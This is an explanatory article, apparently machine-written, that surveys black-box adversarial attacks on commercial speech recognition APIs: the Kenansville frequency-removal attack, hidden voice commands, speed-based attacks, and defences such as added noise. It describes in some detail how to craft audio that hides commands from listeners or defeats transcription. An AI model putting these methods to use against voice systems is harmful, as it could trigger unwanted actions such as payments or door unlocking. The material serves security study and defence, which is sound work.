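# Black-box attacks on cloud speech recognition services

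## Speech services, adversarial audio and how an attack is measured

A cloud speech recognition service receives a recording over the internet and returns a transcript. Companies rent such services to caption video, transcribe phone calls and accept spoken commands. The system that turns speech into text, called a recogniser or an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, runs on the provider's machines. Customers reach it through an interface called a speech API.

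Adversarial audio is a recording altered so that a recogniser transcribes it differently from what people hear. The original song or speech is called the carrier. Listeners might hear an ordinary pop song while the recogniser outputs a command, or a clear sentence while it outputs nonsense. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot look inside the recogniser and can at most send it recordings and read the answers. Each recording sent and answer received is one query. An attack runs over the line if the attacker sends the audio file directly to the service, and over the air if a loudspeaker plays the audio and a microphone picks it up. Over-the-air attacks are harder because the room and the equipment distort the sound.

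A wrong transcript matters most when software acts on it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Amazon's voice software, which lets people pay by credit card and control vehicles by speaking.

### From recording to transcript

Digital audio is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), so a five-second clip holds 80,000. Zheng and colleagues divide a typical recogniser into four stages, which process the clip in order.

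Preprocessing comes first. It removes frequencies outside the range of human hearing and drops stretches whose energy falls below a threshold.

Next the recogniser computes acoustic features. It cuts the clip into short frames of, say, 20 milliseconds (320 samples) and works out each frame's spectrum, which is the amount of energy at each frequency. An "s" has much of its energy at high frequencies, while a vowel has a few strong peaks lower down. Many recognisers then condense the spectrum into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The program adds up the energy in a set of frequency bands, which are wider at higher frequencies because listeners separate high pitches less finely than low ones. It then takes the logarithm of each band's energy and applies a cosine transform, which summarises the shape of the spectrum in about a dozen numbers. With 13 coefficients per frame, the 250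 frames of the five-second clip reduce 80,000 samples to 3,250 numbers. This discards a lot of detail, probably not the same detail that human hearing discards, so people and recognisers may treat some sounds differently.

The acoustic model takes the features and outputs probabilities for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Older recognisers used hidden Markov models for this step, but neural networks have largely replaced them. Finally, a language model estimates how likely words are to follow one another, so it ranks "I read a book" above the identical-sounding "I red a book".

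In the traditional design, engineers train these components separately. An end-to-end recogniser is a single neural network that converts sound to text, as Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) explain in *Houdini*. DeepSpeech, which Baidu designed and Mozilla released as open source, is the most important example for the early attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that, for each of 50 frames a second, the network outputs a probability for every letter, for the space and for a special blank symbol. Decoding merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so the frames "t, o, o" give "to", while "t, o, blank, o" gives "too".

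Many sequences of per-frame symbols, called alignments, can produce the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a clip has two frames and the only symbols are "a" and blank. The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in frame one and 0.5 in frame two. Three alignments produce the transcript "a": "a" in both frames (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), "a" then blank (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), and blank then "a" (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20). Their sum is 0.80. The negative logarithm of this sum is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which engineers use to train such networks. An attacker who can compute this loss has a smooth measure of how far the recogniser is from producing any chosen phrase.

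### What the services return today

Speech APIs expose much less than that, and how much they expose varies by service. According to Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels*, Speech-to-Text returns a confidence value between 0 and 1 for the whole transcript and, if the customer requests it, one for each word. In the sample output, the transcript "how old is the Brooklyn Bridge" has a confidence of about 0.98.

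Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription*, which documents the latest generation of its speech models, lists word-level confidence as unsupported and adds that the API does return a value, "but it isn't truly a confidence score". Google Cloud's *Chirp 2* includes the same caveat for the previous model. Even for older versions, Google Cloud warned developers not to rely on the confidence field being accurate or always present.

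Amazon Transcribe gives a confidence score for each word or punctuation mark (AWS, *How Amazon Transcribe works*). In 2021, AWS extended word scores from uploaded files to live streams, describing them as the service's own evaluations, which customers should not confuse with measurements of accuracy (*Amazon Transcribe supports word-level confidence scores for streaming transcription*).

Microsoft's Azure returns either "simple" or "detailed" results, depending on which format the customer requests (*Speech to text REST API for short audio*). Simple results contain a status, the text and its timing. Detailed results contain several candidate transcripts with confidence values. Microsoft tells customers in its *Speech to text FAQ* to use the first candidate even if another has a higher confidence value, and Microsoft's sample code in *Get speech recognition results* includes the same warning.

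Some services return only text. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues put Alibaba, iFlytek, Tencent and Jingdong in this group, but the providers may have changed their interfaces since.

When a service returns a confidence score, the score describes the words the service output, which limits its use to an attacker. AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?* is unusually open for a provider's documentation. It explains that the company derives a score for each predicted word from the probabilities of its acoustic and language models, then averages the word scores to get the transcript's score. If an attacker wants "open the door" and the service returns "over the floor" at 0.91, the score does not directly show how close "open the door" came. The score becomes useful once some of the wanted words appear in the transcript, or when the service lists alternative transcripts.

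### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

Write $f$ for the recogniser, $x$ for the carrier and $y = f(x)$ for its normal transcript. The attacker looks for an altered recording $x^*$ that stays close to $x$. In an untargeted attack any wrong transcript will do:

$$f(x^*) \neq y, \qquad D(x, x^*) \leq \epsilon.$$

In a targeted attack the attacker picks a transcript $y^*$ in advance and needs exactly that:

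$$f(x^*) = y^*, \qquad D(x, x^*) \leq \epsilon.$$

$D$ measures the distance between the two recordings, and $\epsilon$ caps it. $D$ might be the largest change to any single sample or the square root of the summed squared changes.

One misspelled word in the transcript is enough to meet the untargeted condition, so Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks on speech as mostly uninteresting. Researchers who do study them tend to also report the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. Two wrong words in a ten-word sentence give a word error rate of 20%.

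How hard either attack is depends heavily on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can read the recogniser's parameters and compute gradients, which tell for all 80,000 samples at once whether raising or lowering each would bring the target transcript nearer. A score-based attacker has no gradients but sees confidence scores or probabilities along with the transcript, and can try a change and check whether the number improved. (This level covers a wide range. Full character probabilities, of the kind DeepSpeech computes, give away far more than one rounded confidence value.)

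A decision-only attacker, also called a hard-label attacker, gets only the final output. Zheng and colleagues write the targeted problem at this level as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(x^*) = \begin{cases} D(x^*, x) & \text{if } f(x^*) = y^*, \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a text-only API, every recording that misses the target transcript gets the same infinite penalty, however close it came. A provider that now returns scores could impose the same limit by withholding them.

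An attacker who cannot query the target has to compute the adversarial audio on a surrogate recogniser, a local one used in place of the target. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that the audio also works on a recogniser other than the one it was computed on. An attacker who can query the target can train a surrogate on the target's outputs, and a surrogate trained this way is called a substitute recogniser.

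### Measuring the alteration

The usual measure of how strong an alteration is, and so roughly of how much people might notice, is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). It compares the power of the carrier with the power of the alteration $\delta = x^* - x$, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

A higher SNR means a weaker alteration. As a toy case, take a carrier of four samples, 30, −40, 20 and −10, whose squares add up to 3,000. An alteration of 10, 10, −6 and 8 has squares that add up to 300. The ratio is 10, and the SNR is 10 dB. Because the scale is logarithmic, modest-looking differences in decibels are large differences in power:

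| SNR | Power of the alteration relative to the carrier | Typical amplitude relative to the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 1/10 | about 1/3 |
| 14.37 dB | about 1/27 | about 1/5 |
| 21.91 dB | about 1/155 | about 1/12 |

The middle row is the average Zheng and colleagues report for their attack on commercial speech APIs. An alteration with a fifth of the carrier's amplitude is not silent, and whether people notice it depends on factors the formula doesn't include.

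SNR doesn't show when the alteration occurs. In the toy case, the attacker could put the whole alteration into the last sample by changing it by about 17. The sum of squares would still be 300 and the SNR still 10 dB, but the alteration would be louder than the carrier at that point. In a real song, a faint hiss under a loud chorus and a crackle in a pause can have the same SNR.

The ear is also less sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones, so Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, filtered their random noise to keep only the part above 7 kHz. SNR counts noise at 7.5 kHz the same as equally powerful noise in the middle of the speech range. It also does not measure whether the added sound resembles speech, which people are good at picking out.

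SNR cannot measure how noticeable a change of speed is. If someone plays a recording 1% faster, few listeners will notice, but the samples soon stop lining up with the original. Subtracting one recording from the other then leaves a "noise" about as strong as the carrier.

Listening tests measure perception more directly. Cisse and colleagues ran an ABX test with about 100 people. Each listener heard an original clip and its adversarial version, then a third clip that repeated one of the two, and had to say which. Listeners answered correctly 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the alterations were very hard to hear. The paper treats the difference from chance as not statistically significant, which may be slightly generous. At least nine people judged each of 100 clips, and for 900 independent judgements, 53.73% would be a little over two standard deviations above chance.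 The judgements were not fully independent, though, which weakens this objection.

The other main measure is the success rate, which can be counted per recording or per command. Suppose an attacker makes five adversarial recordings for each of ten commands. If 20 of the 50 recordings work, and they cover eight of the ten commands, the success rate is 40% by recording and 80% by command. Papers use both conventions, which is one of several reasons their figures are hard to compare directly.

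### Why audio is hard to attack blind

The first obstacle is the size of the input. According to Microsoft's *Use speech to text REST API for short audio*, Azure's interface for short recordings takes single-channel audio at 16 kHz, so a five-second clip contains 80,000 numbers that the attacker can change. Much of the early work on adversarial examples used images of handwritten digits, which have 784 numbers, or small colour photographs, which have 3,072.

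An attacker without access to gradients can estimate them by slightly changing one audio sample, submitting the clip and recording how the score changes, then repeating this for every sample. According to Taori and colleagues, one complete estimate for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries, or about 22 hours at one query per second. A white-box attack may take thousands of gradient steps, and each would need a new estimate. The attacker also cannot safely tune each sample separately, because the features depend on how neighbouring samples combine.

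The other obstacle is that the transcript changes in jumps. Suppose an attacker wants "call home" and the recogniser currently returns "call rome". The probability of "h" at the decisive frame might rise from 0.10 to 0.30 and then 0.45 over three successive alterations, with "r" still ahead. A score-based attacker can read these probabilities and see steady progress, but a decision-only attacker receives "call rome" three times and cannot tell that any of the alterations helped. The transcript changes only when "h" passes "r". A language model can make the jumps coarser, since it favours familiar word sequences and may change several words at once.

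In a targeted attack, almost every recording near the carrier produces a transcript other than the target. Zheng and colleagues describe a very small adversarial region surrounded by a large non-adversarial one, with a sharp boundary between them and nothing outside the adversarial region to indicate where it lies.

### The first attacks, 2017–2018

The earliest of these results on a commercial recogniser came from a transfer attack by Cisse and colleagues, who wanted to raise a recogniser's word error rate directly. The word error rate counts whole mistakes, so it has no useful gradient. Their method, Houdini, multiplies it by a smooth term that reflects how narrowly the recogniser scores its current transcript above the correct one, which gives the product a useful gradient. On their own end-to-end recogniser, at the smallest distortion they tried, Houdini caused a word error rate 2.3 times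 that caused by an attack based on the CTC loss.

They then played some of the clips to an Android phone running the Google Voice application, whose internals they could not see. Google Voice transcribed the originals almost correctly but the altered versions badly. For example, it transcribed a sentence beginning "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". The attack was untargeted, was carried out over the air and involved no search on the target. The paper gives a few examples but no success rate, so it shows that transfer could happen but not how often. Targeted attacks worked poorly even on the researchers' own recogniser unless the wanted phrase sounded much like the original.

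Carlini and Wagner removed that restriction within months, in the white-box setting. They computed gradients through all of DeepSpeech, from the CTC loss back through the feature extraction to the raw samples, and minimised a weighted sum of the alteration's energy and the CTC loss of the target phrase under a cap on loudness. They lowered the cap each time they found a solution, until they could find no solution. They tested 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice, with ten wrong target phrases for each, and reached the exact target for every pair.

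The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning that the alteration's peak was about 1/35 of the carrier's. Their measure compares the loudest sample of each, so it is not an SNR with the sign reversed. They concede that the measure may be imperfect and ask readers to listen to the clips. The attack also worked with classical music as the carrier, at a louder −20 dB on average. In all of these tests, the audio was fed directly to the recogniser rather than played through a speaker. The result proved that targeted adversarial audio existed for a recogniser of this kind, but gave no way to find it without the model's parameters.

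Taori and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech again, but used only its output scores, without access to its gradients. Their genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered clips and scores each by the CTC loss of the target phrase. It mixes audio samples from the better clips to make new ones and adds random high-frequency noise. When progress stalls, it raises the rate of random changes. Once the transcript is within two character edits of the target, the program switches to estimating gradients for 100 randomly chosen audio samples at a time, because estimating them for all 80,000 would take too much computation.

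After at most 3,000 generations, 35 of the 100 recordings were transcribed exactly as their target, a phrase of two common English words. Most of the others came close, and the average transcript across all 100 was 2.3 character edits from its target. The altered clips had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals, which corresponds to an SNR of roughly 9 dB if the added noise was uncorrelated with the original. The alteration was therefore fairly strong, though much of it was in the range where the ear is least sensitive. Zheng and colleagues put the number of queries needed at around 300,000.

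Taori and colleagues set out to address the case of an attacker who gets only text back from an API. But their search needs the probability of every character in every frame, and the confidence values that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and AssemblyAI document are far coarser.

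## Changing frequencies: the Kenansville attack

Preventing a machine from transcribing a conversation correctly is easier than the task Taori and colleagues set themselves, because any wrong transcript will do. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack for this purpose that needs at most 15 queries per recording and uses only the transcript. The intended user is a dissident whose government automatically transcribes phone calls and searches the text for keywords. The name comes from a result in which a recogniser transcribed an altered recording of "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

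The attack removes the weakest parts of the speech and adds no sound to the carrier. It is based on the hypothesis that recognisers depend on parts that people can do without.

### Two ways to take speech apart

The attacker first splits the recording into components and ranks them by strength. One way to do this is the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites a recording as a sum of pure tones. For samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ it computes

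$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

Each $X_k$ is a complex number. Its magnitude $|X_k|$ gives the strength of one tone, and its angle, called the phase, gives the tone's position in time. A one-second clip at 16 kHz has 16,000 coefficients, but half of them mirror the other half, which leaves about 8,000 separate tones spaced 1 Hz apart. An inverse transform recovers the original samples exactly from the coefficients. If the attacker sets some coefficients to zero first, the rebuilt recording lacks the corresponding tones.

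Singular spectrum analysis (SSA) derives its components from the recording itself. Standard SSA slides a window along the recording, stacks the overlapping snippets into a matrix and computes the wave shapes, called eigenvectors, that best account for them. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the signal's energy it accounts for. Unlike a DFT component, which is always a single tone, an SSA component can mix several frequencies, such as those in the repeating waveform of a vowel. As with the DFT, the components add up to the original recording. Engineers use SSA to remove noise by dropping the components with small eigenvalues, and the attack uses the same technique to remove more than noise.

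With either method, the attacker picks a threshold $\tau$ and discards everything weaker. For the DFT:

$$X'_k = \begin{cases} X_k & \text{if } |X_k| \geq \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

### Searching for the threshold

Abdullah and colleagues look for the lowest threshold that makes the recogniser transcribe the recording incorrectly, because if the threshold is too high, people can't follow the speech either.

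As a toy example, suppose a recording of the word "bead" consists of five tones. Their energies are proportional to the squares of their amplitudes:

| Tone | Amplitude | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 10 | 100 |
| 400 Hz | 6 | 36 |
| 900 Hz | 3 | 9 |
| 2,500 Hz | 2 | 4 |
| 3,800 Hz | 1 | 1 |

The attacker first discards the three weakest tones, rebuilds the sound and sends it to the service, which returns "boot". This transcription is wrong, so a smaller change might be enough. The attacker then discards only the weakest tone and gets "bead", which is correct, so the threshold has to go back up. Discarding two tones gives "bid", which is wrong, so two is the minimum and the search ends after three queries. The two discarded tones held 5 of the 150 units of energy, about 3%, which corresponds to an SNR of 14.8 dB.

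This is a binary search, in which each answer halves the range of thresholds left to try. For a clip with 8,000 tones, about 13 halvings narrow the range to a single tone, since $2^{13} = 8{,}192$. Raising the threshold one tone at a time could take thousands of queries. The method assumes that once a threshold fools the recogniser, all higher ones will too. This may not hold, so the search may miss a lower, gentler threshold that would also have worked.

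The search needs no gradient because the attacker adjusts only one number, rather than one for every sample, and already knows which way to move it. It needs no confidence score either, because each step of the binary search depends only on whether the transcript is still correct, and the attacker knows the words in the recording. Unlike in a targeted search, every query is useful because it rules out half of the remaining options.

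The same simplicity makes the attack untargeted. Varying the single threshold can turn our one-second clip into at most about 8,000 different recordings, and the attacker cannot control which mistakes they cause. The chance that one of them is transcribed as "open the door" is negligible. The 15 queries are therefore not directly comparable with the far larger number needed for Taori and colleagues' targeted search.

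### Whole words and single phonemes

Abdullah and colleagues tested six speech recognisers and one speaker identification system, treating all seven as black boxes. The three commercial recognisers were Google's standard model, Google's model for phone calls, and Facebook's speech service, Wit. The three open-source recognisers were two versions of DeepSpeech, and CMU Sphinx, which relies mainly on older statistical methods. The speaker identification system, which recognises who is speaking, was Microsoft's Azure Speaker Identification.

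In the whole-word experiment, the researchers altered recordings of the 1,000 most common English words and measured the distortion as mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per sample. They assumed that people could follow speech with an MSE up to the average that GSM compression introduces on second-generation mobile phones. They consider this limit conservative because ordinary intelligible calls often exceed it. MSE doesn't divide by the power of the carrier, so their figures can't be converted into SNRs.

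Below that limit, the attack eventually succeeded on at least 85% of the words for each of the five recognisers in this test. The SSA version distorted the audio less for the same effect, and every recogniser got at least half the words wrong before the MSE reached 0.01. Google's phone model resisted the attack better than its standard model, probably because Google had trained it on noisy calls. White noise worked much less well. When the researchers added it to 100 single-word recordings, Google's service got only 35% of them wrong, and the recordings scored 1.06 on an automatic measure of call quality that runs from 1 to 5.

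A gentler version of the attack changes only one phoneme in a sentence. The researchers tested it on 240 sentences, containing 7,600 phonemes, from TIMIT, a standard collection of recordings of American speakers. With the DFT, vowels were the most vulnerable, possibly because they are common and have regular frequency peaks that recognisers may have learned too rigidly. With SSA, all kinds of phoneme were about equally vulnerable, presumably because each component mixes several frequencies, so removing one doesn't remove any frequency completely.

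Altering a single phoneme, which lasted 31 milliseconds on average, could garble the transcription of a whole sentence. For this test, the researchers dropped the search and removed a fixed share of the phoneme's components. Wit transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope". On the researchers' page of audio samples, "don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that" becomes "don't ask me cherimoya drag attack". Recognisers use earlier words to predict later ones, so one mistake can cause others later in the sentence. It can also affect earlier words. After a change to the first vowel of "choreographer", Google's standard model transcribed "then the choreographer must arbitrate" as "Democrat ographer must arbitrate", with only the last two words intact.

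To measure how far the errors spread, the researchers compared the transcripts before and after altering a phoneme. They used a similarity score that is 1 when both transcripts contain the same words the same number of times and 0 when they share no words. Wit averaged 0.36 and Google's standard model 0.78, which the researchers took to mean that Wit would get about seven of the next ten words wrong and Google about two. This conversion is rough because the score ignores word order and covers the whole sentence, including the words before the altered phoneme.

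Altering single phonemes also made Azure misidentify speakers. The researchers estimate that doing this reliably would require altering about one phoneme every eight words.

### Transfer between recognisers

A dissident can't query the government's recogniser, so speech altered to fool another recogniser has to transfer to it. In the Kenansville paper, Abdullah and colleagues estimated transfer from distortion, measured as mean squared error (MSE). They used the average MSE of the successful recordings for each recogniser as a measure of how hard that recogniser is to fool. They counted a recording made for recogniser A as transferable to recogniser B if its MSE was at least B's average.

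By this measure, 78% of the recordings made for Google's phone model would work on Google's standard model, 83% on Wit, 87% on the first version of DeepSpeech and 42% on Sphinx. Of the recordings made for DeepSpeech, only 3% would work on Google's phone model and 31% on Wit. An attacker should therefore prepare the audio on the most robust recogniser available. The percentages are less reliable than this conclusion, because a recording can have as much distortion as the second recogniser requires but in the wrong places.

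Members of the same group provided better evidence in *Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to protect audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken tests that websites use to keep out automated programs. They altered 1,000 clips to fool a local copy of DeepSpeech and then sent them to Google, IBM and Wit. The phonetic distance between the original words and the returned transcripts was 48 to 50 for the Kenansville clips on all three services. For clips made with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, it was about 3 on Google, 6 on IBM and 24 on Wit. Some of the gap may come from heavier alteration of the Kenansville clips rather than better transfer from DeepSpeech, but the services clearly did badly on audio that nobody had tuned to them.

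*SoK*, an overview of attacks on voice systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), explains that attacks on feature extraction depend less on the model behind it because engineers write much of that stage by hand and use similar methods across many recognisers. A gradient attack, by contrast, exploits one model's parameters. In the paper's experiments, audio made with gradient attacks almost never transferred, even between two copies of a recogniser with the same architecture, training data and initial random seed.

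### Can people still understand it?

Abdullah and colleagues recruited 89 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had an automated system phone them. Participants listened to a recorded conversation of about a minute, parts of which the researchers had altered, and typed what they heard. Removing incomplete and duplicate entries left 61 participants.

In the statistical test, average accuracy was 98% for unaltered speech and 90% for altered speech, with a p-value of 0.024. The researchers had chosen a significance level of 0.01 when planning the study, so they report no significant difference and conclude that the alteration doesn't hinder comprehension. That conclusion is too strong, because the result would have been significant at the more common level of 0.05, and failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. (The paper's breakdown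 by speaker also gives accuracies for altered speech of 91.8% for the male voice and 100% for the female one, which don't average to 90%.) The data do support the weaker claim that most people understood most of the altered speech, which still matters to the dissident.

A later test suggests that the alteration is often noticeable. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran the DFT version of the attack against seven recognisers of newer designs, using clean audiobook recordings. At SNRs above 20 dB, the attack barely raised the word error rate. Below that level, they found the changes easy to hear.

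They point out that their results are hard to compare with the originals, because the two papers measure distortion differently and use different speech. The samples published with the original attack started from lower-quality recordings, so the attack may work best on speech that is already hard to recognise. This seems plausible, and it would mean the 2019 success rates are too high for clear speech on a good recogniser. Google has also released newer speech models since then.

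### Defences and what they reveal

One of the two defences tested in the Kenansville paper was a detector that transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the transcript of the full recording. The two transcripts tend to disagree for targeted adversarial audio, because the alteration that hides a phrase in the recording works only when intact. The detector's inventors had reported a score of 0.936 against other attacks, on the usual scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It scored 0.527 on 266 Kenansville recordings and 534 ordinary ones, because the Kenansville attack hides no phrase that cutting the recording could disrupt. The researchers had first discarded the fifth of the altered recordings for which Google returned no text.

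The other defence was adversarial training, which includes altered audio in the training data. The researchers tried it on small models that recognise ten keywords. The models became somewhat harder to fool, but accuracy on ordinary speech fell from 85% to 78.6% with the mildest alterations and to 37.8% with the strongest. The researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions from such a small experiment. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) reports that adversarial training gave systems that identify speakers no protection and significantly reduced their accuracy on normal voices. Random changes to the incoming audio worked better because they disrupted the binary search for the threshold. One misleading answer can send that search into the wrong half of the range.

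The simplest and most informative defence, tested in *Attacks as Defenses*, is to add white noise to the altered recordings before transcription. Without noise, the researchers could make Google's service fail on more than 90% of the clips before reaching the GSM limit, but with noise they managed only about 50%. The pattern was similar for Azure and IBM but not for Wit. This test favours the defence, because the researchers made 230 noisy copies of each clip and counted the attack as successful only if every copy produced an empty transcript. A service that transcribes each recording once would benefit less from adding noise.

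It would still gain a lot, judging by Wang, Sun and Li (2023), in *Compensating Removed Frequency Components*. Their defence, ACE, estimates how much of the spectrum the attacker has removed from the share of nearly empty frequencies. It then fills each gap with a weighted sum of the neighbouring frequencies and adds faint white noise. They tested it on attacks that remove 85% of the components, using DeepSpeech and TIMIT recordings:

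| Word error rate | Attack on each phoneme separately | Attack on each word as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| After the attack | 59.7% | 79.4% |
| After the attack, with noise only | 32.2% | 57.0% |
| After the attack, with full ACE | 31.4% | 56.8% |

On these recordings, nearly all of the defence's benefit came from noise. On a second collection of speech, filling the gaps from neighbouring frequencies helped more than noise did. Wang and colleagues also tested ACE against an attacker who knows about the defence and changes the share of removed components every 80 milliseconds. ACE still undid 82.3% of the errors the attack added.

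According to the Kenansville paper, the attack works because it removes weak components that recognisers have learned to depend on. *Attacks as Defenses*, by members of the same group, instead attributes the attack's success to completely empty frequencies, which never occur in natural recordings. Recognisers don't encounter them in training and so respond unpredictably.

The noise results favour the second explanation. White noise contains no information about the deleted speech, so adding it shouldn't help if missing information were the main problem. The logarithm in the feature extraction probably makes the problem worse. A fall in a band's energy from 1 to 0.001 changes the logarithm as much as a fall from 1,000 to 1, although the first change is almost inaudible next to louder sounds. A little noise brings the band back into the normal range. Lost information may still matter in the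 whole-word attack, where more than half of the added errors remained after ACE.

### The reverse: speech that only machines understand

Several members of the group had already attacked feature extraction with the opposite goal. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) distort an ordinary recording of a command, such as "open the door", until people should hear only noise but the recogniser still returns the command. The attacker can choose any phrase, because the original recording already contains it. A Kenansville attacker instead tries to change the transcript while keeping the speech understandable.

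This is possible because different sounds can produce nearly the same features. Many recognisers keep only the magnitude of each DFT coefficient and ignore its phase. The coefficients $3 + 4i$, $4 + 3i$ and $-5$ all have a magnitude of 5, so they are identical at the next step. Reversing a signal also leaves the magnitudes unchanged. The samples 1, 2, 3, 4 and the samples 4, 3, 2, 1 both give DFT magnitudes of 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83.

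Time domain inversion, the first of the paper's four perturbations, uses this directly. The program cuts the recording into very short windows and reverses the samples within each one. The waveform now jumps where the windows meet, which people hear as noise. A recogniser's frames are longer than these windows, so the features of a whole frame are similar, but not identical, to the original ones.

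Random phase generation keeps each coefficient's magnitude and gives it a random phase. It worked less often than inversion, because the attacker doesn't know exactly how the target computes its own transform. High frequency addition covers the command with loud tones above the range of speech, which the recogniser's preprocessing filters out. Time scaling shortens the recording by discarding samples, up to the highest speed at which the recogniser still gets the words right. People may still understand the faster speech, so the researchers combined time scaling with the other perturbations. (Later attacks rely on speed alone.)

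As in the Kenansville attack, the attacker tries a few strengths and only needs to know whether the transcript is correct. For the proprietary systems, the researchers found a working recording in fewer than ten queries.

The researchers tested 12 systems: ten speech recognisers and two Azure services that check a speaker's identity. Seven of the 12 were proprietary: the Azure services and the speech APIs of Google, Bing, IBM, Houndify and Wit. With audio sent over the line, they found at least one working recording for every phrase tested on every system. This 100% success rate is by phrase, usually with four phrases per system, and gives little indication of how often an individual recording works.

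The researchers also tested seven of the recognisers over the air, with the loudspeaker one foot from the microphone. Sixteen of 20 phrases worked on the five proprietary ones: all four on Google and on Bing, three each on IBM and Houndify, and two on Wit. Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 recordings correctly. Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, failed on the first set and transcribed all four phrases only after the researchers switched to less distorted versions.

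The weak point is the evidence about human listeners. Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test, and instead used research on hearing to argue that people would not understand the audio. They rejected online listening studies because researchers can't control the participants' age, hearing or equipment. These concerns are reasonable, but the central claim is about what people hear, and anyone who knows the phrase in advance is a poor judge of that. The group did use Mechanical Turk to gather evidence about listeners for the Kenansville attack later that year.

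## Changing speed: CommanderGabble and time-scale modification

Abdullah and colleagues' hidden voice attack used faster playback only alongside other distortions, but two later attacks rely mainly on changing speed. *Watch Your Speed*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2024, changes the speed of parts of an ordinary sentence until the recogniser gets the words wrong. CommanderGabble, from 2021, turns a command into fast gibberish that people can't follow but the recogniser still transcribes correctly.

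### Changing duration but not pitch

Playing a recording faster normally raises its pitch. If $x(t)$ is the sound at time $t$, playing it $\alpha$ times as fast gives $x(\alpha t)$, which multiplies every frequency by $\alpha$. At 1.5 times normal speed, a voice with a pitch of 200 Hz rises to 300 Hz, which listeners notice at once.

Time-scale modification changes the duration and leaves the pitch alone. A common method, overlap-add, cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and lays them down again at a different spacing. Suppose a program takes a 320-sample frame every 240 samples of the original and places these frames 160 samples apart in the output. The speed factor is

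$$\alpha = \frac{240}{160} = 1.5,$$

so a five-second clip shrinks to about 3.3 seconds. The wave inside each frame stays the same, so a 200 Hz voice still repeats 200 times a second. The program fades each frame into the next. Better versions first shift each frame slightly to line up its peaks with those of the previous one, because misaligned waves partly cancel and sound rough. Placing the frames further apart than in the original slows the speech down.

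The speed can also vary within a recording. *The Overview of Segmental Durations Modification Algorithms on Speech Signal Characteristics* compares algorithms that change the duration of any chosen portion while preserving its pitch contour and power spectrum. An attacker can therefore alter a single 20-millisecond segment. Playing it at 1.5 times normal speed shortens the recording by less than 7 milliseconds.

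### Why unusual speeds cause errors

A recogniser's frames have a fixed length, however fast the speech is. A vowel that lasts 100 milliseconds fills five 20-millisecond frames at normal speed but only two or three at double speed. A short consonant may share its only frame with neighbouring sounds, which leaves the acoustic model little evidence of the consonant.

Slow speech causes different errors. If the attacker stretches the vowel in "to" and a recogniser like DeepSpeech outputs a blank symbol halfway through, the transcript becomes "too".

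Training on people who talk fast probably doesn't solve the problem. *CommanderGabble* (Zhang, Yang and Fang, 2021) points out that people pronounce syllables differently when they hurry, because the tongue and jaw can't keep up. Software compresses a recording evenly, so it produces speech that no human speaker would.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the typical errors with "open the door", which Google Assistant transcribed as "oh panda our" when it was spoken fast. The "d" of "door" disappeared, and the rest of the word became the similar-sounding "our". The end of "open" fused with "the" to make "panda", because at high speed the recogniser can't reliably distinguish gaps between words from gaps within them.

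*Watch Your Speed* reports a much larger study, of 100,000 audio clips, and classifies the errors as deletions, substitutions or insertions, the categories used to calculate the word error rate. A single transcript can contain more than one type. In an example from the untargeted attack, "can I help you" becomes "cannot help you", where one substitution and one deletion turn an offer into a refusal.

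The study attributes these errors to both the acoustic model and the language model. To separate the two, the researchers took 1,000 clips of "take a picture" and compared the correct text with the output of each model. These three texts can agree or differ in five ways, shown here with invented outputs:

| Acoustic model's output | Language model's output | Effect of the language model |
|---|---|---|
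| take a picture | take a picture | None needed |
| take a pikture | take a picture | Repairs the error |
| take a pitcher | take a pitcher | Leaves the error |
| take a pitcha | take a pitch | Replaces one error with another |
| take a picture | take the picture | Creates an error |

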